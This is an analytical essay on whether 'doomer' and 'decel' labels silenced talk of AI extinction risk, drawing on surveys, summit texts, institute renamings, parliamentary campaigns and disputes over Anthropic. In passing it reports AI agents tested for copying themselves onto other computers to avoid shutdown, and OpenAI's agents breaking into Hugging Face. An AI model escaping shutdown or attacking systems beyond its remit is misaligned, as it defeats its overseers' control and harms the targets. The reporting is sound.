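Many researchers disagree with the warnings. Karanam, a member of the University College London team that surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3% named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Researchers usually talk in public about what worries them most, which for nearly all the respondents was something else.

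The disagreement also looks like an ordinary one about what is likely to happen. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to identify the arguments in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many guests from the AI industry. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, for example whether people could recover from an early failure. They seldom disagreed about present facts.

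Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all the topics in the interviews, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. They suggest that pessimists may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. That would fit Kuran and Sunstein's observation that people on the less popular side have to justify themselves more. But the difference is small, and everyone in the sample had agreed to a podcast interview, so we can't tell from it who chose not to speak.

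Money can affect what people believe as well as what they say. Yampolskiy argues that people find it very hard to accept that a product may be unsafe when their careers and stock options depend on it. If he is right, some well-paid researchers never become worried, so they have no concerns to censor.

Loyalty and caution at work also predate the labels. In a 2019 survey, 524 AI researchers said what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. While 31% said they would resign or threaten to, only 25% said they would speak out publicly, even though nobody would have called them doomers for doing so.

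A researcher might also keep quiet because she doesn't want to sound like an advertisement. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon felt he had to deny that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt". That familiar accusation hurts a company employee more than it hurts a professor, and it could discourage someone who wouldn't mind accelerationists calling her a doomer.

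The best-documented restraint on AI researchers' speech was contractual. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They complained that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people from raising concerns. Six of them signed anonymously.

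Those six had something to say and were afraid to sign their names to it. But the letter was about employers, and an agreement like OpenAI's would silence a former employee whether or not anyone on X insulted her. OpenAI soon released most of its former staff from the agreements, so a researcher could compare what they said before and after. Nobody can make the same comparison for "doomer", because people still use the word.

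## Did officials and legislators say less because of the labels?

American officials talked much less about catastrophe in early 2025 than in late 2023, mainly because a new administration with different views had taken over. British ministers kept warning about losing control of AI even as they removed the word "safety" from an institute's name. By autumn 2026 legislators in both countries were discussing extinction more openly than before. No official seems to have said they kept quiet for fear of being called a doomer or a decel.

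### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text with the European Union, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic way of describing an AI that doesn't do what people want and that they can't control.

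The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 did not mention extinction, although hundreds of researchers and executives had used the word that May. The label "doomer" is unlikely to be the reason, because it reached the business news two weeks later, during the OpenAI crisis. Texts that 28 governments have to accept also tend to be mild, as climate scientists know from their own assessments.

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity and not AI safety, which had been the theme of the earlier conference (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He thought governments were usually too averse to risk at such conferences. The dangers he described came mostly from people, such as authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda. Near the end he conceded that not all safety concerns should be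 dropped. He then refused to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News 2025).

President Biden's officials endorsed the Bletchley text, which warned of catastrophe, and at the later summit President Trump's vice president, JD Vance, mocked "hand-wringing about safety". This change in the US government's position doesn't show whether the labels made officials say less, because a different administration was speaking each time.

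Nothing suggests that Vance privately feared a catastrophe and hid that fear in Paris. In July 2024, as a senator, he had already complained at a hearing that the heads of large technology companies talked up the dangers of AI to get rules that would help them. Three months after Paris, he discussed the subject at length with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI may wipe out humanity within a few years. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

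Britain didn't sign the Paris statement either. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took this as a sign that the government wanted growth without much regulation. The government said the text lacked "practical clarity" and didn't deal well enough with national security. If that was sincere, British ministers thought the statement said too little about danger. They may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, which would have been awkward to admit.

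### New names for two institutes

Britain and the United States had each set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as concerns, and announces a new team on criminal misuse. It says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

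*Computing* concluded that the institute would concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change". A minister might say that about any change of name, but he also said things that day that are hard to reconcile with a retreat. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that people must avoid it "at all costs". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that some risks might come "from the models themselves". He had also told the institute to test models wherever they came from.

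This is at least as strong as anything in the Bletchley text. The press release doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who compared only official announcements would wrongly conclude that the British government had stopped talking about it.

The institute dropped its work on bias and free speech, which matter far more to critics of AI's present harms than to people who fear extinction. A minister afraid of looking like a doomer would have cut something else. Kyle may have been thinking of a different complaint, because Vance had just promised in Paris to keep American AI free of "ideological bias". But Kyle said only that other parts of his department were already working on discrimination.

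The institute's later work supports Kyle's account. In April 2025 its researchers published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers, which would make them hard to switch off. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under control.

The American change was more hostile. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he called "pro-innovation, pro-science". He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But he kept much of the testing; the center was to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and evaluate their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.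 That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they were less capable and less secure than American ones.

Extinction is hard to describe as a demonstrable risk, since nobody can demonstrate it in advance. Lutnick's instructions would therefore have given an employee of the center who worried about extinction enough reason to leave it out of her reports, whether or not she had heard that David Sacks was complaining of a "doomer cult" that same month. The label could still have influenced the policy earlier by helping to persuade Lutnick or his colleagues that such worries were foolish, without making anyone afraid to speak.

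### Briefings in Parliament

The evidence from the British Parliament is better because ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, asked many legislators there to take a public position and counted how many did. The group began briefing them in late 2024. It has an interest in describing its campaign as a success.

By mid-May 2025 the group had briefed more than 70 members of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and one in three had signed its statement, according to García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Her later *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that by February 2026 the group had held 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them only with staff, and had more than 100 signatories. García Martínez leads the group's work with British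 legislators and gave the briefings herself.

According to lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, the number of legislators supporting ControlAI's campaign reached 125 on 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. That was about 9% of all the legislators ControlAI could have approached. About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, so a random group would be less likely to sign. The post also recommends giving ControlAI more money, and its writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI.

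García Martínez calls lack of staff time "the main limiting factor" that held legislators back, and she does not list ridicule as a factor. A member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staffers, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Some 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones. A legislator assumed that if a company were building something too dangerous, its board would step in. Neither seems to have been hiding a fear of extinction. Legislators also liked being able to ask "silly questions", which suggests some embarrassment about not understanding AI, rather than about being worried by it.

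Two details are consistent with legislators fearing for their reputations. Several staffers and members told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so supporters were also the hardest to win, and García Martínez writes that the "perceived risk of taking a stance was higher" for the earliest ones. The number of supporters then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which each new one took less effort.

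Granovetter's model predicts this pattern, since each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. But the campaign could have sped up even if nobody had been afraid to speak. Supporters had begun introducing ControlAI to their colleagues, and a busy politician is more likely to meet a colleague's acquaintance than a stranger who sends an email. Sexualised deepfakes had also made harm from AI more visible. García Martínez doesn't quote any legislator who said they had been afraid.

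The wording of the statement also made it easier to sign. It reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction, so signatories don't have to say that they expect extinction themselves. They do assert that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. This is a reasonable way to begin with a sceptical audience, but the signatures don't show that all 125 politicians would warn of extinction in their own words.

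Some British legislators did go further. In debates in December 2025, members of the Commons called for a ban on superintelligence, and the House of Lords has held two debates on the subject. In March 2026, members from three parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) that she wanted the government to treat superintelligence as a security threat. She also wanted serious investment in British AI, so "decel" would not describe her accurately.

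Ministers have other reasons to stay off such a list. They have to defend government policy in public, and they hear mostly from companies. From the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. A minister who hears the companies' case every week may come to agree with it, though the meetings alone don't prove influence.

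### Lieu, Obernolte, Cruz and Sanders

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, looks most like someone who went quiet. In 2023 he said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and signed the statement on extinction. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere to sign it. A year later he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and no longer thought Congress had to crack down on the most advanced models. He told Politico that before writing a law he would want to know what specific harm it was meant to prevent (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*).

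"Doomer" had spread in the press between those two statements. But Lieu's explanation is sensible, because a legislator can fear something without knowing what a law should forbid. Lobbying is another possible cause. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, told Politico that more members were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous.

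Obernolte, also from California, had never sounded like a doomer. In March 2023 he told the New York Times that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the main dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with lasers in their eyes. He was gently ridiculing the fear some months before "doomerism" reached the headlines. According to the Los Angeles Times, by September 2026 he was a sponsor of the Frontier Act, which would place auditors in AI companies and create a federal "kill switch" for shutting down agents in an emergency. He evidently became more willing to plan for an AI that gets out of control, but there is no sign that he was hiding such a fear in 2023.

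Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, moved further. In March 2024 he co-wrote an article in the Wall Street Journal that attacked Biden's plans to regulate AI and praised the light regulation of the early internet. In 2025 he led the effort to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. In September 2026, about two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg.

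It is simpler to suppose that the summer's news frightened Cruz than that he was privately scared all along. He might have been, but nobody has produced a note or conversation that shows it. Being scared also doesn't commit him to regulation, since he could conclude that America must build the most powerful systems before China does.

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, mostly talked about AI as a threat to workers. In October 2025 his staff estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. He had also begun to mention experts who feared people would lose control of AI.

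Sanders called for much tighter limits on AI after Sacks complained of his pessimism in January 2026. In September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would bar anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Later that autumn Sanders called the prospect of losing control of AI "scary stuff" and, in the same statement, attacked the greed of "Big Tech oligarchs". Many of his supporters already distrusted rich technology investors, so an insult from one of them is unlikely to have hurt him much.

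### Incidents, China and voters

Some legislators still spoke openly about AI risk as officials took up the labels, which suggests the labels hadn't made them wary of speaking. In June 2025, the month Sacks first attacked doomers, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party talked openly about the dangers of AGI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that AI from either the United States or China "should not be released until we know it's safe". He asked for caution despite the competition with China that made Vance doubtful about a pause.

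Republicans also spoke up. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was very good at breaking into secure systems, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the experts whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to pay for serious safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office.

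The roundtable took place three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that attack can't have started these conversations. But it gave legislators something specific to investigate, which Lieu had said he lacked. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Hawley was already speaking out before the incident, and had proposed licences for advanced AI as early as 2023.

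In Paris, the Trump administration had mocked worries about AI safety, but in June 2026 Trump signed his order on new models despite the complaint that it was something doomers wanted. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had "spooked the federal government". Evidence of what the models could do seems to have mattered more to these officials than their colleagues' contempt for doomers.

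Voters had also turned against the industry. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had both welcomed data centres and then moved to restrict them. A politician who criticised AI companies in September 2026 could therefore expect some public support, which made it safer to admit a fear of extinction but also more tempting to exaggerate one. Kuran's theory allows for both, so we can't assume that a senator who sounded alarmed in 2026 was being more sincere than when he sounded calm in 2024.

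According to Lichtenberg, the claim that AI could cause human extinction had long been mostly outside "career-safe" political speech. If so, some politicians probably kept it to themselves, but he doesn't name one. People who have left office would find it easiest to admit this. In the days after Coxon's post, a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, but he or she isn't known to have blamed ridicule for any earlier silence. At about the same time, a serving Labour member of Parliament proposed banning "out-of-control" AI development, so politicians didn't have to leave office to call for limits on AI.

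The closest thing to an admission of saying less came from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, before the labels were common in the news. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, he said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He gave this warning even though he clearly knew how it might sound, since he also told people not to lose sleep over it and said he didn't want to be alarmist.

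## How did AI safety advocates respond?

AI safety advocates disagreed about how to respond to the word "doomer". Some asked people to stop saying it. Others looked for a better name, insulted their opponents in return, denied that the word fitted them, or made doom their brand. There is some evidence of how much attention these efforts got, but nobody seems to have measured whether any of them weakened the insult.

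Safety advocates put much less effort into responding to "decel" than to "doomer". People who want AI slowed down have little reason to object that the word misstates their aim, and some campaigners describe themselves in similar but more polite terms. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, is named after the policy it supports.

### Asking people not to say it

The fullest case against the word is *some reasons to not say doomer*, posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author mainly worries that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who reads a good counterargument can lower their p(doom) from 10% to 2% without anyone noticing, but for "a doomer" the same change means leaving a group. The author borrows this idea from the investor Paul Graham, who thinks people argue so badly about politics and religion because their opinions on these subjects have become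 part of their identity.

The author also objects that outsiders imposed the name, which people would consider hostile in most other settings. Members of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, by contrast, chose their own names.

Finally, people use "doomer" to mean different things. When the author began writing, he or she thought it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but a few people at a party understood it differently. The author suggests saying what you mean instead, for example "people who assign 80+% to Doom", and thinks the extra length may be an advantage, because people should find it easier to discuss arguments than to discuss each other.

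One reader of the post thought that social media made people tribal and that dropping a single word would have almost no effect. Another said that such labels were meant to reduce an argument to something people could ignore, so the right response was to stop taking anyone who used them seriously. Others asked whom the post was for, since people who mocked doomers on Twitter were unlikely to read it. The author replied that it was mainly for friendly people who had picked up the word without meaning any harm.

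The best reply came from the critic who had complained that the movement lacked a name its own members endorsed. Somebody would object to "AI safety" because the term now meant a different group with a different programme, and to "doomer" because it was rude. The critic chose "doomer", preferring to be rude rather than inaccurate, but promised to switch if the movement's members agreed on another name and used it themselves.

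That is a fair demand to make of a movement that wants new laws, but it is less fair to someone like Marta, who has given an estimate, supports one bill, and has no power to name a movement. The critic could also have named the policy, since "people who want to ban superintelligence" is accurate and not rude.

The post may have led some people in Berkeley to speak more carefully, but the word kept spreading. Such a request works on people who want to be polite, and David Sacks was not trying to be when he attacked a "doomer cult".

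### Looking for another name

Yudkowsky turned against the term "AI safety" because he thought it had come to mean topics that were easy to publish and fund. His replacement, "AI notkilleveryoneism", clearly excludes topics such as biased hiring software, but it sounds like a joke and would be awkward for a legislator to say in a hearing.

"AI pessimist" is easier to say, but it also covers people like Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are pessimistic about AI in many ways and scathing about predictions of doom. "AI optimist" is also too broad. It could describe a campaigner who expects governments to agree on a treaty against superintelligence, or someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity and looks forward to it.

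Nevin Freeman's search for an alternative ended with "AI prepper". Preppers usually get ready to survive a disaster, as some peak-oil doomers did, but most people worried about AI want to prevent one. Stored food would also be little help in an AI disaster. The critic who wanted the movement to choose a name predicted that if "AI pessimist" caught on, other people would adopt it for their own causes, as Yudkowsky thought they had done with "AI safety".

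"Security" has been more successful. The British government put the word in the name of its AI institute, and some advocates use it too, such as the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance was one of four groups that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November 2026 over the danger of losing control of AI, according to *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

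Governments already have ministers, budgets and laws for security, and a politician who doesn't want to look like a doomer can worry about security without embarrassment. Scott Wiener similarly defended SB 1047 by talking about pathogens and cyberattacks.

But "security" usually means protection from other people, such as hackers or a rival country. An official who thinks of AI in those terms may conclude that their own country should build the most powerful system first, which is the opposite of what most of these advocates want. It is also hard to tell how much the word helps, because the statement ControlAI used to win over British legislators mentions both national security and extinction.

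A new name also won't satisfy people who dislike the policy. A commentator in The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, calls "AI Safety" an Orwellian term that really means "AI Control". He would presumably interpret "AI security" in a similar way.

### "AI risk denier"

Other advocates wanted an insult of their own. In one LessWrong discussion, people suggested "foomers", "vroomers", "Sunnysiders", "AI maniacs" and "Mary Sues", a term for the implausibly perfect heroines of amateur fiction. One participant wanted something as short and catchy as "doomer", with "exactly the same level of implied respect".

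The most serious candidate for a counter-label was "denier", as in "climate change denier". Yampolskiy had already used the term "AI Risk Deniers" in 2021, so a sceptic told to stop saying "doomer" could reply that the other side had started the name-calling.

A defender of "denier" argued that the comparison required only that AI pose a risk of extinction that deserved to be a global priority, not that humanity was definitely doomed. The defender said that anyone who knew the standard arguments and still rejected this modest claim was being irrational. Someone who says there is no risk at all is also making a very confident prediction.

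An opponent agreed that the risk was real but objected that the evidence was much weaker. Climate scientists have trillions of measurements, while the opponent guessed that people worried about AI had perhaps a hundred relevant observations. This matters because of how evidence changes a belief. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that two people start out giving a claim a 1% and a 30% chance, and then see evidence with a ratio of 5. They end up at about 5% and 68%, so they still disagree, although both reasoned correctly. If the ratio is 10,000, they end up at 99% and more than 99.9%. Somebody who still rejects the claim after that is either ignoring the evidence or started with an extreme opinion, and "denier" is a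 reasonable name for them. It would be a poor name for the first person after the weaker evidence.

Another participant pointed out that climate deniers reject measurements of something already happening, whereas people who argue about AI mostly disagree about whether a coming change will be good or bad. An accelerationist may expect as complete a transformation of the world as Yudkowsky does, but welcome it.

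The opponents of "denier" have the better case. AI Impacts' surveys make it hard to claim that the risk is obviously zero, but researchers' answers vary too much to form a consensus that a sceptic could deny. "AI risk skeptic" is fairer, and it is awkward for people who use an insult like "denier" to complain about "doomer". "Denier" also doesn't seem to have spread nearly as far as "doomer".

### "I'm not a doomer"

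Some people who warn about AI have denied being doomers without objecting to the word itself. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. His father had died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much better a few years later, so Amodei already knew that people can die when a technology is delayed, as Marc Andreessen has argued.

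That is a good answer to the charge that he doesn't care about the benefits of AI, but it doesn't address how dangerous he thinks AI is. Two months later he put the chance that things would go really badly at about 25%, which makes him a doomer by AISafety.info's mildest definition.

Jack Clark, his co-founder, tried to express both optimism and fear in the October 2025 essay that Sacks attacked. He compared people to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. Normally the child would find that the shapes are only clothes on a chair once the light is on, but in Clark's version they are real creatures.

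A week after Sacks's attack, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril". He also said he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance about making the most of uses that help people, such as medical breakthroughs. He emphasised what he and the administration had in common, but didn't withdraw his warnings.

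Amodei defended himself again in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker blamed his warnings for the American backlash against data centres and asked him to be more positive about his industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) quotes him as replying that his messages were "about equally balanced between risks and benefits". He thought the real problem was that ordinary people didn't trust companies or governments. He added that a better criticism would be that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

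Earlier that year the Financial Times had counted words in the two companies' statements, posts and articles. About five in every thousand words from Anthropic or Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, roughly eight times the rate for OpenAI and Sam Altman. The count shows that Anthropic warned more than OpenAI, but not whether Amodei was balanced, which depends on how often he talked about the benefits.

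To some extent, a denial of this kind must protect the speaker by leaving the label on somebody else. When Amodei says he is no doomer because he understands the benefits and doesn't want to slow things down, he implies that the word would suit someone who does want to slow things down. Tom, who wants an international ban, may be just as eager for new medicines, but this defence doesn't help him. Amodei could have said instead that calling people doomers is a bad way to answer them.

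Nothing suggests that he meant to expose other people, and he does disagree with those who want to stop. But they may disagree less about the danger than his denial implies. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that more senior staff at AI companies were generally more concerned, as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports. If Marks is right, some executives may be more frightened than the campaigners they want to distinguish themselves from.

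The denials have not persuaded hostile critics. The Dossier still called Anthropic "the most doomery company in the industry" in November 2026. The denials also did not help Anthropic answer the accusation that it exaggerates the danger to advertise its products. In June the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, only days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long called such statements "doom marketing". Sounding more hopeful probably makes that suspicion worse, because executives who say they fear AI but keep building it have even more to explain if they also sound cheerful.

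City AM's headline that September, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, has the same tension. In the article, a spokesperson responds to Jacob Coxon's resignation by saying that Anthropic had always been open about "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". That wording suits a company that has to reassure investors without contradicting its own researchers.

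### Making doom the brand

Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur, hosts the show *Doom Debates*, on which he argues with guests about whether AI will kill everyone and asks for their p(doom). The title is close to reappropriation, in which a group adopts an insult as its own name. Critics gain little by calling him obsessed with doom when he has already put the word in his show's title. Other people worried about AI have called themselves doomers online, usually after others had used the word to belittle them.

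The LessWrong author who disliked "doomer" thought that reclaiming the word might work. People may have started calling rationalists "Rats" to be rude, and rationalists now use the name without much discomfort. But the author still advised against it, because even a friendly label can make it harder to change your mind. Membership in a community is fairly stable, while an estimate of the risk from AI should change with the evidence. For example, the host of a show called *Doom Debates* would be in an awkward position if a guest convinced him that everything would be fine.

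Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is blunter. The title doesn't include the insult, so this isn't strictly reappropriation, but they refused to soften the claim that people were mocking. Soares had told other advocates to do the same. The title is also less fatalistic than it sounds, because the deaths are conditional on someone building superhuman AI. Its bluntness still excludes people who think the risk is lower.

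The book became a New York Times bestseller, so the title evidently didn't stop people from buying it. The sales show that it got attention, but a hardcover can reach the list with several thousand sales in a good week. The authors had also asked sympathetic readers to preorder, so many of the first buyers probably agreed with them already.

Nobody seems to have questioned people before and after they read the book, which researchers would have to do to find out whether it persuaded anyone. Publicity for the book may have made people more worried, as the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did, but a reader can become more worried without accepting that everyone will die or supporting a ban. Later polls couldn't isolate the book's influence either, because respondents had also been reading about layoffs, data centres and OpenAI's runaway agents.

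The audience for a debate show is also self-selected. People who click on *Doom Debates* are presumably interested in doom, and a high view count wouldn't show which side won.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, many advocates publicly turned against Anthropic, the AI company that had warned most about AI. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they wrote that the company warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company".

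The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. At least 80 prominent people had signed by the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The Swiss news report *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) gives about 430 signatures by the following evening, and the organisers later counted more than 1,000. Members of the public could sign through a form on the website, so the later totals are a better measure of the statement's reach than of expert opinion.

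The early signatories are an unlikely mix. Nate Soares and the heads of PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who helped found e/acc as Beff Jezos. Émile Torres, who blames doomers for starting the AI race, signed alongside several of them. Other signatories include Gary Marcus, who once asked whether he counted as a doomer, and Thomas Dietterich, who had complained about a survey's "AI-doomer" perspective. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

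They could agree partly because the signatories' claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" can be read in different ways. The Center for AI Safety complains that the company tried to weaken safety bills. An accelerationist could sign the same sentence because he thinks Anthropic wants strict rules that would burden its rivals, which is Sacks's complaint. Verdon's signature therefore doesn't show that he has come to favour caution.

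Two of the charges rest largely on Anthropic's own documents. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Its filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude, its AI model, helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The filing presented this to investors as an advantage, though Anthropic's leaders had publicly described it as a danger.

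The charge about lobbying is more debatable, since Anthropic supported California's SB 53. The National got no immediate reply from the company, but Amodei had answered similar criticism in October. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei listed choices such as backing that law, delaying the release of Mythos and refusing to sell to China-based companies. Thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

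People who are equally worried about AI can still disagree about Anthropic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets the company's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. In the plan's favour, a successful company has more influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably led competitors to improve some of their safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to give it less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research meant to justify the race.

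The Center for AI Safety's newsletter also argues that AI safety organisations and researchers hold back from criticising Anthropic because they fear losing future funding or jobs. The fear is plausible, since Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. But the newsletter names nobody who kept quiet, and it overstates its case when it describes the company's leaders as roughly the field's only funder, since Dustin Moskovitz's organisation has also given large sums. If the claim is right, these people kept quiet because they were afraid of offending a wealthy ally, not because of the word "doomer".

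The statement failed to put off investors. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering ever. The statement may have been better at showing that warnings about AI aren't just advertising for AI companies, because people who were helping Anthropic sell its products would hardly have chosen that day to call the company reckless.

The commentator in The Dossier was unmoved and divided the field into "monopolistic doomers", who trust Anthropic to build powerful AI, and "perma-moratorium doomers", who want to stop everyone. His point about power was reasonable, because the signatories object to a company amassing it, yet MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would gather AI chips in declared facilities and monitor their use. People who distrust Anthropic may also distrust whoever runs and inspects that system.

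The commentator was wrong, however, that both groups of doomers "fiercely oppose" open-source AI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models, signed the statement, as did the founder of an investment firm devoted to open-source companies. The commentator lists Max Tegmark, Hendrycks, Soares and the leaders of ControlAI as signatories, but leaves out Verdon, who also signed and would be hard to call a doomer of either kind.
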